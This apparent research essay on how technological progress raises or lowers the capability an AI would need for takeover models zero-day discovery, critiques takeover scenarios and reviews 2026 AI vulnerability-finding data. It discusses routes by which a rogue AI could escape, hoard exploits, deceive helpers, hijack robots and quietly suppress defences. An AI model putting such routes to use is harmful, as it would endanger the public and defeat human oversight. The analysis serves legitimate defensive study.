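Success could be the territory an army captures or the number of computers a hacker breaks into. Investment could be money, soldiers or a measure of capability. From this function Garfinkel and Dafoe define the "ratio-for-success". Pick a level of success S\*, find the smallest investment that would let the attacker expect it, and divide the defender's investment by that amount:

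R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}

A higher ratio means an easier attack. If the defender invests 10 and the attacker needs at least 4 to succeed, the ratio is 2.5. The smallest A that succeeds, here 4, is the closest thing in the model to a takeover threshold. The inverse of the ratio, here 0.4, is the attacker's minimum investment as a share of the defender's.

### Ten flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. A system has N flaws. The attacker and the defender both search for them, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The model assumes that:

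- what one side finds has no connection with what the other side finds;
- no new flaws appear during the search;
- each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until it has found every flaw.

The attacker therefore finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger than N. In the same way, the defender finds and fixes D flaws, up to N. Because the two searches are unrelated, the chance that the defender missed any particular flaw is the share of all flaws that it missed. Multiplying the attacker's finds by this chance gives the expected number of zero days:

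E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose the system has ten flaws and the attacker needs one zero day. Setting the formula equal to 1 gives A × (10 − D) / 10 = 1, so A = 10 / (10 − D). The figures in this table were calculated for this report.

| Defender's effort | Least effort the attacker needs | Attacker's effort as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
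| 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| above 9 | cannot succeed | – |

Above 9, the defender leaves less than one flaw unfixed on average, so even an attacker that found all ten would fall short.

The attacker's minimum effort rises with each row of the table, so an AI whose abilities never changed would fall behind. With an effort of 1.5, for example, it could succeed only while the defender's effort was below about 3.3.

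The attacker's share, by contrast, falls from 1.11 to a low of 0.4, when the defender has fixed half of the flaws, and then rises again. As a result, an attacker that always has half as much effort as the defender can win only for a period. When the defender has 2, the attacker has 1 and needs 1.25, so it fails. It succeeds while the defender has between about 2.8 and 7.2, and then fails again, even though the ratio between the two sides' efforts never changes.

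In this model, attacking always gets harder for an AI of fixed capability as others improve, but for an attacker that improves along with them, it gets easier at first and harder later.

### Gaps, then saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides have searched only a little, they have mostly found different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws that the defender missed. On average, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws when each side has an effort of 1, 1.6 at an effort of 2 and 2.5 at an effort of 5. After that, the defender has already found most of the flaws the attacker finds, and the number falls to 1.6 at an effort of 8 and zero at 10.

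They find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The defender must guard a long border without knowing where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly. The attacker can concentrate its soldiers in a few places, up to the number that can usefully fit. It needs a large local advantage to break through, because soldiers behind cover are hard to dislodge. When both armies are small, the border is thinly held and the attacker can easily get that advantage somewhere. As both armies grow, the whole border becomes well defended, and the attacker can no longer fit enough extra soldiers into any one place to break through.

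Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with an example in which there are ten possible points of attack, the attacker needs a local advantage of two to one, and one unit is the most soldiers that fit at one point. By their formula, 0.8 units of attackers get through when each army has 1 unit, 1.2 when each has 2, and 0.8 again when each has 4. When each has 5, none get through, even though the armies are still equal in size.

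Their historical example is the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies used deception to make the Germans guard many possible landing sites, then concentrated their forces on five beaches. They still struggled, and congestion on Sword Beach suggests that they could not usefully have landed many more soldiers there at once. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have held every plausible site more comfortably. If both had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough soldiers to achieve anything on the mainland.

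The second half of the pattern depends on whether the defender can cover every opening. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can in missile defence, because a ship's interceptors are inaccurate and would get in one another's way if it fired enough of them to form a wall. If each interceptor stops its missile half of the time, and every missile that gets past hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors land five hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred land fifty. So more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a swarm of defensive drones has a better chance of filling the space around a target, but they aren't sure.

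In some rough notes, the economist Tom Cunningham distinguishes between plugging holes and watching them. If the defender can plug each hole it finds, better searching by both sides eventually favours the defender, because the holes run out. If it can only watch them, better searching favours the attacker, because the defender has limited attention and the list keeps growing. An AI attempting a takeover could use both kinds of hole. Engineers can permanently fix a flaw in an operating system, but there is no permanent fix for corruption among officials, so somebody has to keep watching for it.

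### If new flaws keep appearing

The assumption that no new flaws appear is the easiest to doubt, since companies write new software all the time. For an attacker that needs one zero day, the formula simplifies to

A = 1 / (1 − D/N)

so the attacker's minimum effort depends only on the fraction of flaws that the defender has fixed. Suppose that the number of flaws grows from 10 to 40 while the defender doubles its effort from 5 to 10. It used to fix half of the flaws and now fixes a quarter, so the attacker's minimum effort falls from 2 to 1.33. This is again this reference's own calculation. The defender would have had to quadruple its effort, to 20, just to keep the threshold where it was.

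The example assumes that one unit of effort still finds one flaw. That is reasonable if the extra flaws come from four times as much code of the same quality. If they came from worse code, they might also be quicker to find. If each unit of effort found four flaws, the defender's 10 units would find all 40 and lock the attacker out.

In the simplified formula, most of the benefit from hardening also comes late. Fixing half of the flaws only doubles what an attacker needs, while fixing 90 percent multiplies it by ten and fixing 99 percent by a hundred. A defender that fixes flaws faster than new ones appear could therefore work for years with little visible result and then become nearly impossible to attack.

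*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI systems that look for software flaws, treats whether finding flaws ever uses them up as an open question because earlier studies reached different results. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) argues that the supply of flaws is inexhaustible, but also describes the best-known evidence against this. Over seven and a half years and 15 releases of the OpenBSD operating system, people reported flaws in its original code less and less often. But the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years, and new code kept adding more.

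Mozilla is more hopeful. After using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search its Firefox browser for security flaws, it concluded in *The zero-days are numbered* that the flaws are finite and that defenders can now find them all. It reasons that people design a browser in separate parts so that other people can check it, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. It adds that if AI writes so much of the code that nobody understands it any more, the number and complexity of flaws might grow as fast as the ability to find them, or faster.

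Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a version of both possibilities for attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that trick a chatbot. They assume that each unsolved attack has at least some minimum chance of being found in every round of testing, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them. If there are finitely many possible attacks, the defender eventually blocks them all with probability 1. For example, with ten attacks and a 10 percent chance of finding each one per round, 53 rounds are enough to be at least 95 percent sure of blocking them all.

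If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender still blocks each one eventually, but there may never be a time when it has blocked them all. A persistent attacker can use whichever attack is open today, even if the defender will block it next year.

Growth also spreads the defender's effort over more targets. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) presents a model in which defending each system becomes worthless as the number of systems grows, if what the defender learns from an attack on one system does not help it protect the others. If that knowledge carries over fully, the number of systems stops mattering. But defenders have little incentive to share information about attacks, because most of the benefit goes to others. Firms and states may therefore spend too much on their own defences and too little on pooling what they know.

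### When both sides find the same flaws

The assumption that the two searches are unrelated favours the attacker. Suppose instead that both sides find the flaws in the same order. An attacker can then get a zero day only by searching further than the defender, so it needs an effort of D + 1. Against a defender with an effort of 5, it needs 6 rather than 2. The attacker's share never falls below 1, so there is no longer a period in which a weaker attacker can win.

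Independence was a fairly good assumption when people did the searching. The *SoK* survey cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7 percent of privately held zero days each year. AI seems to have changed this. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that the Linux security team's private mailing list had become hard to manage because people with similar AI tools kept reporting the same flaws (Security Boulevard, *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*, 2026). New Linux documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that several researchers often find the same flaw on the same day when they use AI.

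Controlled tests also suggest that AI systems tend to find, and miss, the same things:

- In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), researchers ran each model five times on the same code. Of the 158 known flaws that the models found, 134 turned up in all five runs.
- Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight AI agents 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws. The best agent found 78 percent of the flaws and the worst 33 percent, but all eight missed the same 23. If their mistakes had been unrelated, fewer than one flaw would have escaped all of them.

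The overlap is far from complete when the models differ. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether cheaper models could rediscover flaws that AI had already found. Scanning the code several times helped, and using a different model for each scan helped more, because the models missed different flaws. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had seven models search 12 parts of Windows without the source code. They found 146 previously unknown flaws. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found such a flaw, another model had already examined the same piece of the program without reporting a problem.

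The true threshold probably lies between the two extremes, depending on how closely the defenders' AI resembles the rogue one. A rogue copy of a model that thousands of companies also use to check their software would struggle to find flaws they had missed. A model that only one laboratory had, or that thought in an unusual way, would be much closer to the independent searcher in the table.

### Effort is not intelligence

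In the model, an attacker can find enough flaws by searching more, so a weak AI could make up for its weakness by running longer or in more copies, like the hundreds of millions in Karnofsky's scenario. In practice, a weaker AI may be unable to find some flaws however long it searches.

Kim and colleagues found signs of this. In the final third of its allotted output, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws, nearly twice as many as in the second third. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept submitting reports in their final third but found only one and two new flaws respectively, so more effort would have helped them very little. Sol's rate of discovery was still rising, which suggests that even its developers' best tools were far from finding all the flaws in Windows.

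This limits what saturation can do for a defender. Suppose that two of the ten flaws are too subtle for the defender's AI but not for the attacker's. The defender can never get past an effort of 8, so an attacker with an effort of 5 can always succeed. A more intelligent attacker can therefore keep a way in that the defender can't close through ordinary effort. Mozilla doubts that such flaws will matter much. It had not seen AI find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it expects that to remain true of software that people can understand.

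Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that their model covers only increases in an existing form of force, and leaves out new forms. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), their article for a wider audience, illustrates the difference with dreadnought battleships. The first dreadnoughts were a new form of force, while those that Britain and Germany then raced to build were a larger quantity of an existing one. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the effects of larger quantities are easier to predict, but they allow that AI's greatest effect might come from something new. This is a serious gap when the model is applied to takeover, because the AI that people worry about most is one that does something nobody has thought of.

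### One round and one flaw

The model also has only one round. Both sides invest and search, and at the end the attacker either has zero days or does not. Garfinkel and Dafoe guess that more rounds would not change the basic pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth.

Later work suggests that the defender's speed can matter a great deal. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which new flaws keep appearing and the defender finds them and queues them for repair. Attackers who know about a flaw attract more attackers until the defender fixes it. In this model, the expected number of attacks on each flaw stays finite only if the defender both finds and repairs flaws faster than the group of attackers grows.

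In the main example, the attackers grow at a net rate of 0.15, while the defender finds flaws at a rate of 0.25 and has spare repair capacity of 0.20. Each flaw is then attacked 34 times on average. When AI doubles both sides' capabilities, spare repair capacity rises to 1.20, but the discovery rate rises only to 0.50, while the attackers' net growth rate rises to 0.55. The expected number of attacks becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay hidden long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers.

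This result depends partly on what Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed. When capability doubles, attackers recruit others twice as fast but lose interest at the same rate as before, so their net growth nearly quadruples. In a second version, where a flaw attracts fewer new attackers as time passes, the average stays finite. Still, like the table, the example shows that equal progress on both sides can shift the balance.

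Repairs also cause a problem that a single round does not show. Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that a published fix lets attackers work out what the flaw was and then attack anyone who has not installed it. He expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, after a rough transition for organisations that are slow to update. An AI already looking for a way to escape or seize computers might get its best opportunities during that transition.

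The world also has many defenders, and some are weaker than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to organisations that lag behind in technology. If a large bank defends with an effort of 8 and a small electricity company with an effort of 2, the attacker needs 5 against the bank and only 1.25 against the electricity company. How much the average defence matters depends on whether the attacker can use weakly defended organisations to reach strongly defended ones.

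Finally, exploiting one flaw falls far short of a takeover. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero days and only damaged some machinery. If the attacker in the table needed four zero days, its minimum effort against a defender with an effort of 5 would rise from 2 to 8, and it could not succeed at all once the defender's effort passed 6. Real software has many more flaws, though, which makes it much easier to get several zero days. If there were 1,000 flaws and the defender spent an effort of 500 to fix half of them, an attacker that needed four zero days would still require an effort of only 8.

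An AI with zero days would also have to get past people and machines that were watching for it, and the outcome would depend on how quickly they noticed it. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker that must overcome several defences before anyone detects it. In the model, a small change in the defenders' speed relative to the attacker's changes the number of attacks exponentially.

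*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) comes closest to a direct test of equal effort. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4, both attacked and defended computers in hacking contests. It repaired 54.3 percent of the flaws as a defender and got into 28.3 percent of the machines as an attacker. But the defender's advantage shrank or vanished when the defender also had to keep the machines running and prevent every intrusion. A civilisation defending itself against a takeover would have to do both, since it could not switch off its power stations and hospitals while searching them for flaws.

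## Ways in which progress raises the threshold

In the zero-day model, the defender can grow stronger only by searching harder for flaws. A real civilisation can also use AI for defence and develop technology that closes off a route of attack before any AI can use it. Human-level AI can do research for it, and its institutions can learn from earlier incidents. These measures take time, so they matter most under a gradual takeoff, in which people widely use strong but not overwhelming AI for years before superintelligence arrives.

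### Routes that close early

Yudkowsky has often illustrated takeover with a story about a single AI with internet access. It emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines the size of bacteria. These spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. People in the story have only the defences that existed when Yudkowsky told it.

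In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argues that by the time an AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have radically advanced human research or have killed people "in more boring ways". He reasons that developers reward AIs for doing impressive things, so training would favor a system that showed its abilities over one that hid them. Any AI that could design molecular machines would therefore come after others that had done something slightly less impressive, and people would already be using those.

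The two halves of this claim have opposite implications for the takeover threshold. If research has leapt ahead, the AI with nanotechnology faces a much stronger civilisation and needs to be more capable. If earlier AIs have already killed people by more ordinary means, the threshold was lower than in Yudkowsky's story, and a weaker AI has crossed it. Christiano takes the second possibility seriously, and thinks a takeover could be an abrupt coup.

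He also thinks that aligned AIs could use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. If thousands of firms already run AIs that rent the spare servers and compete for well-paid online work, Karnofsky's escaped AI can get much less computing power and income to grow with, even if nobody is looking for it.

Matthew Barnett makes a related argument, that Yudkowsky overlooks how people prepare for attacks they can see coming. He expects nanotechnology to develop step by step and to spread across many organisations, which would develop defences alongside it. For example, he suggests people may be able to upload their minds to computers before any AI can build machines as good as living cells, and an uploaded person cannot die of a biological virus. The example is weak, because uploading may well be the harder technology and most people would presumably still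 have bodies. But the general argument doesn't depend on it.

A critic answered that there is no good reason to expect steady progress. Nobody has a theory of how much capability a given investment in AI will produce, so a training run with ten times the money and a better design might produce an AI quite unlike any other at the time. The critic added that nanotechnology was only one example, and that an AI might instead win followers as a prophet does, or read all of a country's documents and use blackmail to gain control of weapons.

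This is a good reply to anyone who thinks preparation makes takeover impossible, but a weaker reply to the claim that preparation raises the threshold. An AI that has to find a route nobody has thought of needs more ability than one that can use a route described in books. How much more depends on how many unanticipated routes there are, which nobody knows.

### Human-level AI before superintelligence

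Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research raised a similar objection to the expectation in *The Problem* that superintelligence will soon follow human-level AI. He argued that if AIs about as good as people at software engineering, computer security and other remote work exist for several years first, superintelligence would arrive in a world very different from today's. It would be far more obvious how important AI is, and researchers could have studied when and why AIs turn against their developers. People could also use the human-level AIs for research and for jobs they did not trust a superintelligence to do.

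Only some of that research would raise the threshold. If human-level AIs discover how to give a superintelligence better goals, the superintelligence becomes less inclined to take over but no less able to. The threshold rises if the human-level AIs make the world harder to take over, for example by repairing old software or finding ways to detect a stronger AI's attempt to take over.

Shlegeris still put the chance of AI takeover at about 35 percent. He expected some danger from the human-level AIs themselves, though he thought people could probably control them. His opponents doubted that even three years with near-human AI would change their conclusion. One of them found every proposal for using that time far-fetched and expected the proposals to fail together, so having many would not help much.

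Fast progress limits some kinds of defence more than others. Christiano expects that an AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research, so defenders might get a lot of research done even in a short takeoff. But defence also requires testing vaccines, installing software updates and passing laws, which AI speeds up much less.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

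Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors.

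Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts much of AI 2027 for the sake of argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) but rejects its ending. He points out that in the scenario the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

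Buterin goes through the AI's weapons in turn, starting with disease. He estimates that better air in buildings could cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, though he puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out once that number falls below one. A factor of 18 would just about achieve this, but a factor of 10 would not. An engineered virus might also be more contagious than measles, although Buterin thinks defences could become far better than his figures assume. He also expects machines that sequence genetic material in the air to detect an unknown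 virus before it has infected everyone.

Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the end, because if anyone can use an AI that is excellent at finding bugs, developers will run it on their own code before they release it. He accepts that some bugs will survive, either because people's intentions are complicated or because nobody bothers to perfect unimportant code, but he thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes.

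He also proposes using AI to defend against superhuman persuasion. Each person would have a loyal AI on their own device that watches for manipulation, as an app in Taiwan already does for scams and rumours. Getting everyone to adopt one quickly would be very hard, but politicians, civil servants and some programmers could have such tools much sooner.

Buterin expects such a war to harm people, but he argues that an AI which already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that its attack would partly fail might deter it from attacking. The defences he describes also depend on Consensus-1 not controlling all of the world's police and other physical security, not being able to hack every country's defences at once, and not controlling information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He therefore warns against building one dominant AI in the hope that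 it will be benevolent, because that would remove the countermeasures people would need if it weren't.

In comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than his story, and that defence has more room to develop if AI progress takes longer. He also agrees that a rival with trustworthy AI could defeat any particular attack, including a biological one, if it prepared carefully.

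But he doesn't think such a rival would exist. He imagines that by 2028 the leading AIs and their companies have absorbed, partnered with or crushed their competitors. Misaligned AIs then produce almost all the new medicines and machines, and can leave out whatever would get in their way. No one in the scenario has learned how to make an AI loyal, so the personal AIs that Buterin wants would not be available. Kokotajlo adds that even if hackers could not touch France's power grid, France would still have to beat an enormous army of robots built in the United States and China.

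The researcher Tom Davidson doubted that the AIs could hold back defences without being noticed. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list, and a good idea missing from the AI's list would look suspicious. Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AIs to OpenAI, which many people would like to adopt reforms that limit its own power. OpenAI can take vague steps in that direction, and the public will never agree on whether its failure to do more is sinister.

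Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to in their exchange. Buterin is right that it makes no sense to assume one side has 2030 technology while the other has 2025 technology. Kokotajlo can accept this, because in his scenario only one side remains to develop new technology. So a more capable world is harder to take over to the extent that someone other than the AI attempting the takeover has the new capabilities.

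### Capability, power and recovery

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence": capability, which is roughly what a system can do, and power, which is roughly what it can bring about in the world (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains absurdly implies that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

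Progress can raise the threshold even without new weapons or vaccines, because a given capability brings less power when everyone else has something similar. A system that could have made a fortune on the stock market in 2020 might not beat other traders' AIs today. Power can also depend on other people, as Stalin's did on the enormous number who obeyed him. A LessWrong commenter, otto.barten, argues that intelligence needs society's help to become powerful, and that society will help only an AI aligned with it. The second claim is too optimistic. The Aztecs' neighbours helped Cortés without sharing his aims, and an AI could deceive or bribe its helpers.

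*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes how institutions respond to failures. Automated trading probably contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. An AI that tried to start a similar panic today would face these curbs. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Such failures are one reason why high-stakes fields adopt AI slowly, in some cases decades after its invention. Slow adoption makes takeover harder because it gives AIs less control that they could abuse, but it also delays the use of AI for defence.

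It is less clear that institutions will learn from incidents involving rogue AI. After OpenAI's system hacked into Hugging Face, the incident came up at the Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. Eli Pariser reports in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that one leader of an AI company had become substantially more worried about losing control, and that the news had reached people who pay little attention to AI. These changes in opinion may or may not lead to better defences.

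Yudkowsky, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, thinks people usually don't put defences in place against new dangers. Even after Covid-19, he says, governments did not stop laboratories from making viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences. He also asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. In 2019, Christiano gave humanity even odds of rising to a challenge like AI, but the pandemic lowered his estimate.

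*Infinite Potential* describes seven crisis games that the research organisation RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. Former officials and other players had to respond as China used disinformation to exploit Americans' anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks. They struggled to work out who was responsible in time to act, and found the government's usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses inadequate. The attacker in the games was a state, but an AI that attacked in the same way would benefit from the same confusion. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, blames poor preparation on incentives. Everyone benefits a little when society is better prepared, but a few organisations bear the cost, so nobody spends enough.

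Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want resilience to be central to how society manages AI risk, and call it the most neglected part today. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think it is enough to align models or keep them out of the wrong hands. They think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.

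*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, divides society's responses into avoidance, defence and remedy. If an attack shuts down the electricity grid, the remedy is to be able to restart it from nothing. If deepfakes deceive half the voters, the remedy is to hold the election again. These remedies don't stop an attack, but a takeover succeeds only if people cannot reverse it. An AI that shuts down a country's grid gains little if engineers can restart it a day later, so it would also need to be able to stop the engineers.

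### Software security in 2026

This year offers something close to a test. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find zero days and write exploits for them without human help. Anthropic withheld it from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

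One flaw that Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw, now fixed, would have let an attacker host a convincing fake bank website. Glasswing's partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, but on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was in the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Glasswing's partners therefore had a head start of nine weeks to repair all their software, less than the 90 days that developers usually get to fix a single flaw before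 its finder makes it public.

The number of flaws that defenders found and fixed varies greatly with who was responsible for the software:

| Software | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, by May | 271 | 271 |
| Glasswing partners' software, April to July | at least 129,000 verified | no public total |
| Open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, to 2 November | 37,966 candidates, of which reviewers confirmed 6,009 | 217 |
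| Microsoft products, October alone | no public total | more than 1,400 |

The figure for partners comes from a survey, and Anthropic expects it to be a large undercount, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Microsoft warned in May that its updates would keep growing. Its October total was higher than that of any earlier full year, and Microsoft credited language models for this, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

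The open-source figures have caused the most argument. Anthropic's public ledger lists 5,276 flaws as real and distinct. It marks 217 of them, about 4 percent, as fixed and 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, and the other 193 still await a report. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, instead compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is too harsh because most of the findings are candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026).

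Very few flaws have been fixed so far, and the gap between candidates and fixes is growing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in early September. Over the next two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws and recorded only 15 more fixes. The true number of fixes may be higher, because Anthropic did not update the ledger from May until September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger covers only the open-source part of the project, so it leaves out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly.

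There are too few people to check and repair the flaws that AI finds. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had enough staff to check only about 6,000 by hand. It began to let maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who had asked for all its findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 described no vulnerability and he had confirmed six as low-severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A maintainer who has to read dozens of reports like these has less time to repair serious flaws.

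VulnCheck counted 442 flaws whose discovery the public catalogue credits to Anthropic's researchers or Glasswing, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them so far. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic suggested. It could also mean that defenders found the flaws first, which was the purpose of the project.

The overall figures are less reassuring. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that over 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November and that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of them, much the same share as before. The number of exploited flaws has therefore roughly doubled, from about 700 to about 1,400.

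Defence had only partly caught up by December. Mozilla could fix what it found because it owns Firefox, employs engineers and can send updates to its users. Microsoft is in much the same position, but volunteers who maintain a small library used by thousands of companies are not, and AI has given them far more reports than they can handle. In the simple model, finding a flaw does not count as defence until somebody fixes it. An AI as good as Mythos that escaped today could probably find many of the 4,866 reported flaws.

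Since October, Anthropic has also tried to keep defenders ahead by giving vetted security teams access to its best models with fewer restrictions than the public faces. A small group that tests power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks has the fewest restrictions. Defenders can then keep an advantage even after a comparable model is on general sale.

The absence of a disaster is only weak evidence about a takeover. Most attackers in 2026 were people who wanted money or secrets, and they needed only a few good flaws at a time. An AI that wanted control might collect flaws for years and exploit none of them until it was ready, so it would not show up in the statistics. Safeguards on the public models may also have prevented some of the harm that the repairs appear to have prevented. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven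 months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, while its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. If so, known flaws became more dangerous as soon as similar models spread.

Defenders also had their nine weeks only because Anthropic chose to give them that time. Another company might have released the model immediately, and a misaligned AI that found the flaws first would have had no reason to report them.

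### Slower fixes in biology

Software is a favourable case for defenders, because one engineer's repair can reach every copy of a program within days. Buterin's proposals for stopping disease take longer to carry out, because somebody has to install the lamps and filters in each building. Davidson, in the discussion with Kokotajlo, expects broad physical measures like these to take several years. New drugs and vaccines also have to go through clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI may speed up drug discovery while the trials still take years, and they suggest that simulated testing and better regulation could shorten them.

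An AI that could design a dangerous virus might therefore face almost the same buildings and immune systems for years after such designs first became possible, while a hacking AI would lose some of its best openings within weeks. But the slower defences also cover more threats, because a filter or germ-killing lamp works on viruses that nobody has designed yet, whereas a software update removes only the flaws that somebody has found.

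## Ways in which progress lowers the threshold

Technological progress will bring better air filters and patched software, but it will also bring robots, automated laboratories and offices full of AI agents, which an AI seeking control could use. It would have to build less for itself, and it could do more damage with cheaper tools. It would also face institutions whose staff had forgotten how to work without AI and which had authorized many copies of it to act for them. All of these changes also help defenders, though not always to the same degree.

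### Ready-made machines

An AI that escaped today could write, hack and pay people, but it would have few ways to move physical objects. The AIs Karnofsky describes might recruit people to do this, and any of those people could tell others. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* that an AI needn't invent industrial machines if it can take control of existing ones. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing DNA-synthesis laboratories to develop its own biotechnology.

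Few of today's machines would suit this purpose. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. But most do a narrow job in one place, so a hijacker could stop a car plant much more easily than make it produce something else. Humanoid robots might one day do most physical jobs, but they are rare. Firms bought about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian report on the federation's figures. Many buyers wanted them to generate training data for AI models rather than to work, and the carmakers testing them typically had fewer than ten.

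Armed forces are automating faster. On 30 September, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would supply autonomous and robotic systems to the whole American military. Drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The day after Hegseth's speech, the US Army told its buyers to prioritize fielding autonomous artillery and rockets, combat vehicles and mine-clearing systems by fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

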